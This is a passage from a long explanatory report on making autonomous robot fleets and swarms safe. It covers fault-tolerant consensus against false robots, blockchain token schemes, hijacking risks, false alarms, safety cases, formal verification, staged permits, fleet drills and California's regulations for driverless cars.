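A false value can survive this filter, but then it can do little harm. If a false value above the robot's own survives, the robot must have discarded F values at least as high. At most F neighbours are false, including the one whose value survived, so at least one of the discarded values was honest. The false value therefore lies between the robot's own value and an honest neighbour's. This guarantee fails if more than F neighbours are false. For example, if F is 1 and the robot hears 40, 44, 100 and 100, it discards only one of the 100s and ends up at 62.

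The honest robots also need enough links between them, or they will discard values they need in order to agree. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its group. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), W-MSR is certain to work if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no robot has more than F false neighbours, so a 3-robust network is enough to tolerate one false neighbour per robot.

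Suppose a network has at most F false members in total, and each of them sends the same value to all its neighbours. The honest members can reach consensus exactly when any two separate groups of robots meet one of two conditions. Either every robot in one of the groups has at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group, or at least F + 1 robots across the two groups have that many neighbours outside their own group. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) gives a computer-checked proof that no weaker condition is enough.

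*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) points out that having many links does not guarantee agreement. For example, suppose there are ten robots on each side of a river, and each hears the nine others on its own side and one on the far side. Everyone on the left holds the value 40 and everyone on the right holds 60. With F = 1, each robot discards the one value it hears from the far side. The two sides never agree, even though every robot is honest and has ten neighbours.

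Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo tested W-MSR with 20 simulated robots that had to estimate what share of a floor was white. The true share was 75%, and up to seven robots always reported zero. With plain averaging, one false robot typically increased the error in the honest robots' estimates by more than ten percentage points. W-MSR with F = 2 tolerated up to about three false robots.

The robots in the test had only 2.4 neighbours on average, while both network conditions require at least three for every robot when F = 2. This made the test difficult for W-MSR, but robots in real streets may well have as few neighbours. W-MSR also failed when a single robot invented new identities (a Sybil attack), because each identity counted as another neighbour.

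### Making false reports expensive

The same 2020 study proposed a blockchain as an alternative. A *blockchain* is a shared record that every member keeps a copy of. Members add entries in linked blocks, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. A *smart contract* is a program stored in that record. All the members run it and accept its result.

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tried this with up to 24 small wheeled robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. The robots again estimated how much of a floor was white, this time 25%. A robot must deposit 40 tokens to send an estimate. If the estimate is close enough to the swarm's current one, the robot gets its deposit back with a bonus, and otherwise it loses the deposit. The bonus comes from the lost deposits, so when 13 out of 16 robots send acceptable estimates, they share the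 other three's 120 tokens and gain about 9 each.

Every robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This adds up to 220 tokens by block 1,024, which takes more than four hours to reach. A robot whose estimates are all rejected can therefore send only five in that time. An invented identity has no tokens and gains nothing.

With nine false robots out of 24, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. Each setting had only five runs with real robots, but 20 simulated runs gave similar results.

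The method needed modest storage and bandwidth. In a simulated ten-hour run with 120 robots, the record grew to about 74 megabytes and each robot sent about 2 kilobytes a second. The delay is a bigger problem, because a new block takes at least 15 seconds, and a waste tricycle at 40 km/h covers about 170 metres in that time. The method might suit decisions about which bins are full, but it is far too slow for avoiding collisions.

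Like any majority rule, the filter can fail when honest robots are not a majority. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), half of the original robots always reported zero, and the swarm's estimate sank towards zero. Honest robots that joined later could not correct it because the contract rejected their reports as outliers.

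The limit can be estimated from the accepted margin, which Zakir and colleagues give as 10 percentage points. The 2023 paper gives 20, but reports of 0% would then often have passed, so 10 seems more likely. If a share f of the first reports is 0% and the rest are 25%, the first average is 25 × (1 − f). The honest reports of 25% are within 10 points of this average only if f is at most 40%. Nine of 24 robots is 37.5%, just under this limit.

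A robot can send false reports that stay within the margin. In simulations by Zakir and colleagues, some robots always reported 9 points below the current average, which gradually dragged it down. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) describes a related weakness, in which a robot can earn tokens by behaving well and later spend them on manipulation. When there were three or more such robots, they consistently earned more than the honest ones.

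Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed margin with a vote. Each robot lists the members it suspects, using any detection method, and a robot that appears on at least half of the lists has to leave. Newcomers can vote only after contributing a set number of valid estimates. In the hardest test, the swarm began with 12 honest robots, and the researchers added two false newcomers for every robot it expelled. When newcomers needed one valid estimate to vote, false robots at times made up the whole swarm. When they needed ten, the false robots' share reached 80% and fell below a third only after the researchers stopped adding more.

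This result is promising for swarms that belong to several owners, but the evidence from real robots is thin, with one run of eight robots for each of four settings. A single company's fleet probably doesn't need a blockchain, because the company can keep a trustworthy record of its own machines.

### Hijacked machines

Filters and votes work only while most members are honest and working properly. An attacker who takes over one robot leaves the majority intact, but an attacker who gets a password or key that every machine accepts could take over most of them at once. Digital signatures don't solve this, since a hijacked robot signs its false messages with a genuine key.

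The channel that delivers software updates is just as sensitive, because whoever controls it can replace the program in every machine and so take control of the fleet. Operators can require a separate signature on each update and keep the signing key off any computer connected to the internet. Releasing updates in stages also helps if an intruder can't skip the stages.

Researchers have disclosed weaknesses of both kinds in commercial robots. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a flaw in several walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The robots shared a built-in encryption key, and a compromised robot could in principle have infected others within Bluetooth range. In August 2025 another researcher reported that the online service of Pudu Robotics, which makes serving and delivery robots for restaurants and hospitals, did not properly check who was allowed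 to command the robots. In February 2026 the owner of a DJI robot vacuum found that his login also gave him access to about 7,000 other people's machines.

None of these cases involved a robotaxi or street delivery fleet, so they provide little evidence of how well the operators of such fleets protect their vehicles. But they show how a single mistake in a shared key or central service can expose thousands of machines.

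*Isolation* limits how far an intruder can get. If each robot has its own key, stealing one key exposes one robot. If a fleet of 4,000 is split evenly among 40 separate groups of servers and credentials, a break-in at one group exposes 100 robots. Within each robot, the computer that handles messages should not be able to override the one that controls the brakes. A hijacker could then perhaps send a delivery robot to the wrong street, but could not make it drive into somebody.

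*Revocation* means that the rest of the system stops accepting a stolen key. It works quickly for machines that are online, but a machine without a connection doesn't learn that the key has been revoked. Keys that expire every day solve that problem, but a fault in the renewal service could then lock out the whole fleet. A car whose key has been revoked should still drive itself to a safe place before it stops, as should a car that has lost its connection.

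### False alarms

Suppose an operator checks 4,000 cars once a day, and 40 of them have a fault. If the check detects 95% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy cars, it flags 38 faulty cars and about 40 healthy ones, so just over half of the cars the operator takes off the road are healthy.

Checking more often removes many more healthy cars. With an hourly check and independent errors, a healthy car has a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in a day (1 − 0.99^24), so about 850 healthy cars would be removed. If the daily check removes a car only after two alarms in a row, false removals fall from 40 to less than one, and the check still finds 36 of the 40 faulty cars.

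That calculation also assumes the errors are independent. If low sun causes a false alarm, a second check will probably give the same false alarm, as will the checks in every car facing the same way. The cars also share the detector software, so a mistake in it can take much of a healthy fleet out of service in one evening.

Early mistakes can also have lasting effects. In the 2023 token experiments, two honest robots sent poor estimates at the start, lost their tokens and had less influence than the others for the rest of a ten-hour run. In the swarm that votes, expelling an honest robot makes room for a newcomer that may be worse.

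The response to a suspected fault should depend on how dangerous the fault would be. A car with a doubtful brake sensor has to stop soon, even if the alarm is probably false. A waste robot with a doubtful fill sensor can keep working while the others ignore its reports, until a mechanic can look at it that evening. An operator could also limit how many machines the software may withdraw in an hour without a person's approval. If the fault is real and most of the fleet has it, that limit will keep dangerous machines on the street for longer, so someone who can lift it needs to be on duty.

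## How can a fleet or swarm be shown to be safe before it is let loose?

A new fleet has no crash record, and even an established fleet may have to operate for decades before its record shows how often the whole fleet stops at once. An operator therefore has to argue for safety from tests, simulations and sometimes mathematical proofs. These can show fairly convincingly that particular failures stay small, but they can't establish in advance that a whole fleet is safe. The main standards concentrate on single vehicles and rarely prompt an operator to show that failures across a fleet stay small.

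### A safety case for 40 waste robots

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers divide one broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. Zoox (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a safety case whose target is a car significantly safer than a human driver. The company adds up the remaining risks from hardware, software and operations.

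Suppose a town wants to replace its rubbish truck with 40 robots under a central dispatcher. The top claim might be that from 5 a.m. to noon, on mapped streets without ice, the robots injure fewer people than the truck did and do not hold up emergency vehicles. A very short case could look like this:

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot hits somebody | It stops within two metres from 10 km/h | Track tests, supervised trips | People unlike those in the tests |
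| A robot breaks down in an alley | A crew removes it within 20 minutes | Crew logs | Several breakdowns at once |
| Many robots lose a shared service | No single lost service leaves more than ten machines blocking traffic | Simulation, fleet drills | Full kerbs |
| A remote assistant gives a wrong answer | No single answer can send a robot into the path of traffic | Hazard analysis, planted questions | Poor pictures |
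| An update contains a mistake | No update reaches more than four robots in its first week | Release records | Mistakes that take longer to appear |

The claim about lost services needs exact definitions. "Service" should include the mobile network, the dispatch server, satellite positioning, the map server and the depot's power supply. "Blocking traffic" could mean a robot standing in a lane for more than two minutes.

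Suppose 30 of the robots are on the street when the network fails, and each has an 80% chance of reaching a free kerb by itself. On average, six will block traffic. If the robots succeed or fail independently, more than ten will block traffic in about 2.6% of outages. If each robot's chance of reaching a kerb rises to 90%, that happens in about 0.01% of outages.

On market day, however, parked vans reduce the kerb space available to all the robots at once. If each robot's chance of finding a space falls to 60%, an average of 12 robots block traffic, and the claim fails in 71% of outages. The weakest part of this case is therefore its reliance on kerb space, which the operator does not control. Sending out only 15 robots on market days would reduce that share to about 1%.

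### Hazards in the control loop

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is used to find hazards that a list of possible part failures would miss. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that it covers accidents caused by interactions between components that all work correctly. This suits fleets well, since most of the Waymo cars that waited at San Francisco junctions where the traffic lights were out had no defective parts.

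*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control loops, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that lead to losses. Remote assistance is a small enough loop to show how this works. A car sends pictures and a question, a person answers, the car decides whether to move, and new pictures show the result. If the answer is "go ahead", it can be unsafe in four ways:

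| Problem with the answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Nobody replies, and the car stays in front of an ambulance |
| Given when it should not be | The assistant approves passing a school bus with its signals on |
| Too early or too late | The answer arrives after a pedestrian has started to cross |
| In force for the wrong length of time | Permission to treat a district's lights as dark continues after the power returns |

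The analyst then asks how each of these could happen. A remote assistant might approve passing the school bus because the picture is blurred, because the question is framed for a quick yes or no, or because 50 other cars are waiting. Each cause suggests a requirement, such as cancelling an answer if the scene has changed since the picture was taken. Koopman (2026) stresses in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* that every role in remote assistance carries safety responsibilities. Drawing the whole loop makes it harder to blame only the assistant who gave the approval.

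*Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Pimentel and Guska, 2026) extends the method to many cars with many remote operators. It counts congested junctions and blocked emergency responders as losses, alongside crashes. The unsafe actions it identifies include timid driving, which a crash-focused analysis might well treat as harmless. Its scenarios include a power cut, a wireless outage, slow communication and overloaded remote operators.

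*Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) combines STPA with fault trees and other methods to study a generic fleet with an operations centre and a maintenance centre. It identifies 20 main hazard scenarios and ranks them by their effect on safety and the resources needed to address them. The ranking is qualitative, so it can guide how resources are used but cannot show that the remaining risk is small.

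STPA does not give probabilities, and it can miss whatever the analysts leave out. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) identifies remote operation as an important source of unsafe control actions, but leaves human control errors out of its example to focus on the vehicle's surroundings. That limit is reasonable for a research paper, but a fleet operator who made the same choice would miss human errors like the wrong answer in Austin.

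### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a brake controller that stops responding. ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a robot's camera may work perfectly, but its images may not let the software tell a black rubbish bag from a crouching person at dusk. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes these two standards as insufficient for highly automated vehicles and presents UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complements.

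UL 4600 requires a safety case and prescribes the topics it must address, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), used light road vehicles as its example and did not try to provide extensive prompts for other machines. The third edition, apparently still the latest, added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A company with pavement robots or street sweepers can use the standard, but may have to work out many of the relevant questions itself.

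UL 4600 calls for a safety case that covers essentially everything that matters for safety, so the case should include fleet-wide failures such as a network outage that strands 40 robots. But the standard's prompts about single vehicles make such an outage easy to overlook. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (2026) lists a safe and comfortable stop after a lost connection among a vehicle's safety functions, but 40 robots could each stop this way and together block a street.

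Newer proposals pay more attention to operations. Uber's (2025) safety guidelines for its self-driving partners cover remote operators, incident management and fleet maintenance. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) proposes a shared database of hazards for centres that control ships. It also applies the idea behind ISO 21448 to the people who work there, since an operator may not have enough information to do the job even if every screen works. Pimentel and Guska come closest to addressing the problem of a whole street fleet, but they set no limit on how many cars may stop at once.

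### Simulation, fault injection and monitors

Simulation is the cheapest way to test a claim about the whole fleet. The town could simulate 10,000 network failures at random times, using real records of parked cars, and count how often more than ten robots block traffic. This would reveal the market-day problem if the parking records included market days. Dixon points out in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* that simulations and trials with real robots can find errors only in the scenarios that somebody constructed.

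In *fault injection*, testers cause faults on purpose and watch how the system responds. They should include partial failures. A dispatch server that takes 30 seconds to respond may do more harm than one that has stopped completely, because the robots keep waiting for it. Milner and colleagues recommend testing one kind of fault at a time so that the result can be traced to that fault. This is a good start, but real emergencies combine faults. Twenty kinds of fault make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testers need to choose the combinations that a single event could cause. An earthquake, for example, could cut both the power and the phone network.

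Fault injection shows what follows from a fault, but says nothing about how often that fault will occur.

A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that checks a rule while the machines are working. In the waste fleet, it could count the robots standing in traffic lanes, stop sending robots into the area when the count reaches six, and call out every available crew when it reaches ten. It can catch situations that nobody simulated. But if it needs the same mobile network as the robots, it will stop receiving data during the outage it is supposed to detect, so each robot also needs a simple monitor on board.

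### AERoS, a process for swarms

It is harder to show that a swarm is safe because nobody programs its overall behaviour directly. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) took a process for assuring machine learning and adapted it to swarms. They note that existing robot standards cover individual robots, and that general guidance for autonomous systems, including UL 4600, does not target swarms either.

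Their example is a public cloakroom where robots store and fetch jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. AERoS has six stages, and each produces documents, or artefacts, for the safety case:

| Stage | Work | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Describe the swarm, its surroundings and its hazards | Safety requirements for the whole swarm |
| Requirements | Set measurable limits and check them by expert review and simulation | Limits on collisions, stationary robots and contact with people |
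| Data | Decide what robots can sense and share, and how to test them | Test environments, measures and a log of assumptions |
| Behaviour | Write rules for individual robots and test the group | The chosen rules, a design log and test results |
| Verification | Check each requirement with a suitable method | A log of results |
| Deployment | Install the rules in real robots and test them in realistic conditions | A list of gaps between testing and reality, and integration results |

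At every stage, the team also fills in part of a standard argument that links its evidence to a claim. Together these arguments form the safety case. If a later test reveals a problem, the team goes back to an earlier stage.

The cloakroom requirements are an example of limits set for a whole group. At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots may have been still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery area. Fewer than five may ask a trained person for help at the same time. If 10% of the swarm loses all communication, the number of stationary robots must not rise by 10% or more. One proposed monitor flags a robot whose speed is zero once a counter has reached 100.

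Abeywickrama and colleagues present these numbers as examples, and some would need changing for a street. The 10% limit on stationary robots would allow none in a swarm of five. The communication requirement covers the loss of a few radios, but not interference that disables every radio in the building. Another requirement assumes that people carry devices that tell the robots where they are, but a town cannot expect every passer-by to carry one. The paper leaves a worked example of the whole process to future work. AERoS is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but so far there is little experience of how well it works.

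### Checking every possible path

*Model checking* uses a program to explore every path through a simplified model of a system. Probabilistic model checking also calculates how likely each outcome is.

Imagine one waste robot and the gate of a fire station. Each minute, a robot that is away from the gate has a 10% chance of moving near it. A robot near the gate has a 5% chance of blocking it, a 50% chance of leaving and a 45% chance of staying nearby. If the robot starts away from the gate, it can block the gate within three minutes in three ways:

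- away, near, blocking: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005
- away, away, near, blocking: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0045
- away, near, near, blocking: 0.1 × 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.00225

The total is 1.2%. Continuing the sum for an hour gives 37%, so these rules would not meet a requirement to keep the chance below 1%. A model checker can also print a path that breaks the requirement, which helps the designer find the cause.

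Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, did this for a small version of the cloakroom, with five robots in a room 3.7 metres square. The robots were never to enter an area in front of the fire exit, measuring 85 by 185 centimetres. The team ran 1,000 simple simulations and ten detailed ones, and used the averaged results to build models for a checker called PRISM. In the model based on the simple simulations, PRISM found a path on which a robot entered the forbidden area after about 11 seconds.

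Five trials with real robots confirmed the problem. On average, a robot was in the forbidden area for 73 seconds of each 200-second trial, compared with 46 seconds in the detailed simulation. More than one robot was in the buffer zone around that area for 44 seconds, compared with 11 seconds in the simulation.

The violation was to be expected, because the robots wandered at random and had no information about where the exit was. The forbidden area covers about 11% of the floor, so if five robots were equally likely to be anywhere, at least one would be in it 46% of the time, or for 91 seconds. The simulations detected the problem but underestimated how long it lasted. Under a limit of 60 seconds, the simulated swarm would have passed and the real one would have failed.

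PRISM also showed that the robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding things than doing their job. This could lead to a *livelock*, in which machines keep moving but make no progress. The team plans to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour and suggests a radio beacon to keep the robots away from the exit.

This kind of check is exhaustive only for the model. If the simulation leaves out wet floors, so does the model that PRISM examines.

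### Too many states

The number of possible situations also grows exponentially with the number of robots. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) describes robots on an 8-by-8 grid. Each robot can be on any of 64 squares, face any of four directions and be in one of two movement modes, which makes 512 states. Three robots have 512³, or about 134 million, combinations of states. Four have about 69 billion, and ten have about 10²⁷.

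Antuña and colleagues reduced the number of states by treating arrangements as the same if they differ only by a turn or shift of the whole group. On a 6 by 6 grid with three robots, this cut the time for one check from almost ten hours to seven minutes. But on the larger grid, the method divides the number of states by at most 256, while each extra robot multiplies it by 512, so adding one robot more than cancels the reduction.

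Models with continuous movement are even harder to verify. In one set of tests in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), the verification program verified swarms of one and two robots almost instantly, but with three it reached its 60-second limit without an answer.

### Proofs for swarms of any size

In *parameterised verification*, the engineer describes one robot as a template, and a program checks whether a property holds for swarms made of any number of copies of it. One common technique is to prove that if the property holds for swarms up to a certain size, it holds for all larger ones.

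Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, combined this with fault injection. They studied the Alpha algorithm, a simpler relative of the beacon-seeking swarm's rules, in which a robot turns back when it has too few neighbours. Their program let some robots go the wrong way, miscount their neighbours or remain in the wrong mode of movement. With one robot in four faulty, every healthy robot would always reconnect with others, whatever the size of the swarm, but this was no longer certain with one in three faulty.

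No number of trials could give such a general result, but the proof's assumptions are narrow. All the robots start from the same template, and they move on a 5 by 5 grid whose opposite edges join, so no robot meets a wall or a dead end. The proof also doesn't cover robots that stand still while their radios keep working, the fault that held back the beacon-seeking swarm, so it doesn't show that a swarm can survive a quarter of its motors failing.

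Small changes to a model can also change whether a swarm passes a check. Antuña and colleagues checked whether all the robots in an Alpha swarm would eventually connect, and found a possible run in which one of three robots never rejoined the others, even with no faults. The results differ because the models differ in details such as how many neighbours a robot needs. A safety case that cites a proof should therefore state those details next to the result.

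No algorithm can always decide whether a group of robots is safe. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* for robots that move at different times on a ring of any size. An algorithm can decide if the robots all move in step, but street robots do not.

Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, added probabilities, which matter because most swarm rules involve chance. Their procedure does not always reach an answer, and it allows at most one fault at each time step, so it cannot model a frost that jams many sensors at once. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extended the approach to robots that use neural networks. For now, these proofs seem most useful for finding mistakes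 in a swarm's rules before anyone builds the robots.

### Growing in stages

Operators can also start small. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes five stages for robotaxis, from tests with a safety driver to a full commercial service. The number of driverless cars per 250,000 residents could rise from 50 to 100, 500 and finally 1,000. Early driverless service would run in the evening, at up to 25 mph and mainly in quieter districts.

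To enter the final stage, a company would need 5 million driverless miles, with no more than 125 stops of over two minutes and two retrievals per million miles. SFCTA calls its thresholds placeholders. It says the framework is mainly for managing risk by limiting the public's exposure while evidence accumulates, and is not a statistical proof of safety.

Early results depend heavily on luck. In the framework's simulated example, a company has one minor crash in its first 309,000 driverless miles and goes on provisional status. A company whose true crash rate was exactly at the limit would have a one in three chance of at least one crash over the same distance.

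For fleets, the greater weakness of a limit per mile is that a fleet can meet it even if many cars stop at once. At 125 stops per million miles, the 1,593 stoppages in the San Francisco blackout equal the allowance for 12.7 million miles. A city fleet that drives 500,000 miles a week could have such a blackout every six months and still meet the limit, if it had no other long stops. The limit on retrievals is stricter, because the 63 retrievals equal the allowance for 31.5 million miles, which the same fleet would take more than a year to drive. A limit on how many cars may be stopped at the same time would address the problem directly.

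A small fleet also can't reveal problems that appear only in a large one. Fifty cars, for example, will not overload a help desk with 70 people. So before each expansion, the operator should test its staff and servers under the load they would face at the next stage.

### Fleet drills

A fleet drill tests the machines, the staff and the recovery crews together. The waste fleet could run three, which match the main scenarios of Pimentel and Guska. The limits here are examples:

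| Drill | Method | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the network | Disconnect all the robots for 30 minutes without warning the remote staff | No more than ten robots block traffic, none stops on a crossing, and crews clear the lanes within 30 minutes |
| Darken the signals | Make the software treat every traffic light in one district as dark | No robot crosses unsafely or waits over a minute for an answer, and normal rules return within a minute of the end |
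| Flood the help queue | Send staff simulated requests from a fleet twice the size, including a blocked ambulance | Someone answers the ambulance request within 30 seconds, and no wrong answer lets a robot proceed |

Flooding the staff's queue with requests is the safest drill because no robot has to move. It can also measure how often staff wrongly approve dangerous requests. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, the operator needs about 300 dangerous requests with none approved.

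The other two should begin on a closed site and then move to quiet streets early on a Sunday, with an attendant beside each robot. The attendants need a way to move the robots by hand, because a stop command sent over the network will not arrive when the network is off. The fire service should know the time in advance, even if the remote staff do not.

A successful drill is better evidence than a simulation, but it covers only one set of conditions. A Sunday drill, for example, does not test the fleet when the kerbs are full on market day. Even ten successes in a row are consistent with a 26% chance of failing the next time. The operator should therefore eventually repeat the drill under worse conditions, and again after any major change to the software or staffing.

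### Proof of readiness for an earthquake

Philip Koopman told Congress that he is the primary author of UL 4600 (Koopman, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). After the San Francisco blackout, he argued that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require some proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake, according to the Cyprus Mail. He reasoned that a blackout is a milder emergency and the company had already handled it badly. He told Fortune that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

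The argument is strong because an earthquake could disable several safeguards at once. Remote assistants need a phone network, recovery crews need open roads, and police officers who might otherwise move a car would have people to rescue. Koopman also thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars got into difficulty in the blackout, but after an earthquake that order might not reach the cars.

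Waymo pointed to the dark junctions that its cars had crossed and said it was updating the whole fleet to drive "more decisively" during power cuts. That is a reasonable response to blackouts, but it is much less reassuring for an earthquake, when a car may need to recognise a cracked bridge or a fallen power line before driving on.

However, nobody can stage a realistic earthquake, and demanding literal proof of safety would keep every robotaxi off the road. That could lead to more injuries, since Waymo's cars seem to injure fewer people than human drivers do. Human drivers also block roads in disasters, sometimes by abandoning their cars.

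A more practical requirement would be a drill that combines a lost network, dark traffic signals and closed streets. The operator would have to show that most cars leave the traffic lanes on their own, and that a firefighter can quickly move the rest without phoning the company. Koopman's demand seems reasonable in this form.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A company normally writes its own safety case, chooses much of the evidence and earns money if the regulator accepts it. Finishing the document can also become more important than checking that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that the team behind the aircraft's safety case had treated it largely as paperwork, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. A robotaxi company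 with an excellent crash record could easily assume, in the same way, that its fleet would be safe during a network outage.

Safety cases also go out of date. If the operator later halves the crew, the waste fleet's claim that a crew removes any broken robot within 20 minutes may no longer be true, but it can stay in the document.

The objection applies most to vague claims. An operator could say "the fleet responds appropriately to communication failures" after almost any outage, but a count can show whether the fleet exceeded the limit of ten robots. The town could have an independent assessor choose the date of each drill, and require the operator to publish the number of blocked lanes after every real outage. If that number reaches 11, the fleet could be cut to 20 robots until it passes the drill again.

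## What must fleet operators do by law?

Fleet operators can promise to staff their phone lines and retrieve stalled cars, but they have to do so only if a law or permit requires it. California has the most detailed rules, several of which address failures that have already happened there. None of the rules described here limits how many machines may stand still at once.

The table compares California's duties with a notable rule elsewhere:

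| Duty | California since July 2026 | California from July 2028 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Test miles and a safety case | No change | Britain: a separate licence for the operator |
| Remote staff | Training and a driving licence | Enough people to answer at once | China: one person per three robotaxis (guideline) |
| Lost connection | The company describes its plan | No change | China: the car must cope alone (draft) |
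| Emergency instructions | Answer in 30 seconds, pass on area closures in two minutes | Also acknowledge closures in two minutes | Texas: an emergency response plan |
| Retrieval | No duty to send anyone | Send a technician at once | EU machinery: a supervisor can move the machine to safety |
| Reporting | Crashes and some stoppages | Also quarterly records of incidents | United States: crashes |

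### Getting a permit in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. Before a company can apply to run a commercial service, it must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 miles without one (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

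Fifty thousand miles is not much testing. Ten cars could finish a stage in under eight weeks if each drove about 650 miles a week, roughly what Waymo's averaged in late 2025. By the rule of three, driving that far without a failure rules out only failures that happen more often than about once in 17,000 miles. A stage would probably miss a problem as rare as the one behind Waymo's school-bus citations, which came about once every 1.2 million miles.

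Companies therefore have to make most of their argument in the safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what it must contain, including the expected size of the fleet, the average and longest network delays for remote assistance, and how the company tests its plans for incidents. The DMV can ask outside experts to review it. The safety case gives the DMV some of the information that companies withheld from Senator Markey, although companies can ask to keep parts of it confidential. But the list has no separate item for how many cars could stop if one service were lost.

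The rules on lost connections have a similar weakness. A company must monitor its driverless cars over a redundant network and describe what the cars will do if the link fails. For commercial services, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to explain how a failing car will stop safely, which includes moving out of the traffic lanes "to the extent practicable". That is the right aim, given that cars in Wuhan stopped in fast lanes. But the company only has to describe its method, and the rule doesn't set a minimum share of cars that must stop safely.

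### Thirty seconds and two minutes

AB 1777, a 2024 state law, created duties towards emergency workers that took effect on 1 July 2026. The company must keep a free phone line for them and answer it within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link that lets an official standing beside it reach a person within 30 seconds. That person must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

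The requirement to answer the hotline within 30 seconds addresses a failure that occurred during the San Francisco blackout, when a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. It also prevents a company from treating the hotline as a minor part of its call centre. But a person who answers in 30 seconds may still be unable to free a car that is boxed in or has a flat battery.

Emergency officials can also send an *emergency geofencing message*, which names an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. A car at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in that time, so a nearby car may reach the scene before the company has to act.

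The company must issue its instruction by the deadline, but the cars don't have to leave by then. The DMV narrowed its wording after commenters objected that an earlier version went beyond the 2024 law, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. In its public announcement, the DMV is stricter and warns that a company may lose its permit if its cars enter or stay in a closed area. A company can at least always meet the narrower duty, even when its cars cannot leave because the street is full.

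The Presidio jam happened three days after the duty took effect. It is unclear whether anyone sent a closure message that evening. A company has 30 business days to give officials what they need to start sending these messages, so a city that first asked on 1 July could have waited until mid-August. An early message might have helped a lot, since Waymo's cars were in trouble before the fireworks began. But the law defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected, so it may not let officials use these messages to keep cars away from a planned event.

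The DMV cannot renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies. For a company that wants to add cities, this may be a stronger threat than a fine. The DMV can also cut the number of cars in an area, shorten their hours or restrict the weather conditions they drive in. It can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did with the freeway ban of November 2026.

An open federal recall of the driving software is also a ground for immediate suspension. A recall can cover a whole fleet, so the DMV could in principle stop every car. A narrower restriction is usually more sensible. For example, if a defect affects only freeway driving, the cars can be kept off freeways but stay on city streets, where they crash less than human drivers do.

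Police officers can now also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has to pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine under the DMV's rules. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens afterwards.

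### Which stoppages count

The testing rules require a monthly list of *immobilisations*. Each entry gives the time and place, how long the car stood there, who moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle. The company must also report whether several of its cars were stuck in traffic lanes within 50 metres of each other at the same time, which is the closest these rules come to measuring fleet failure.

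It would have detected the robotaxis stuck together in the Presidio. It would probably have missed much of an outage like Wuhan's, where cars stopped on several ring roads, but anyone who sorted the entries by time would see the pattern.

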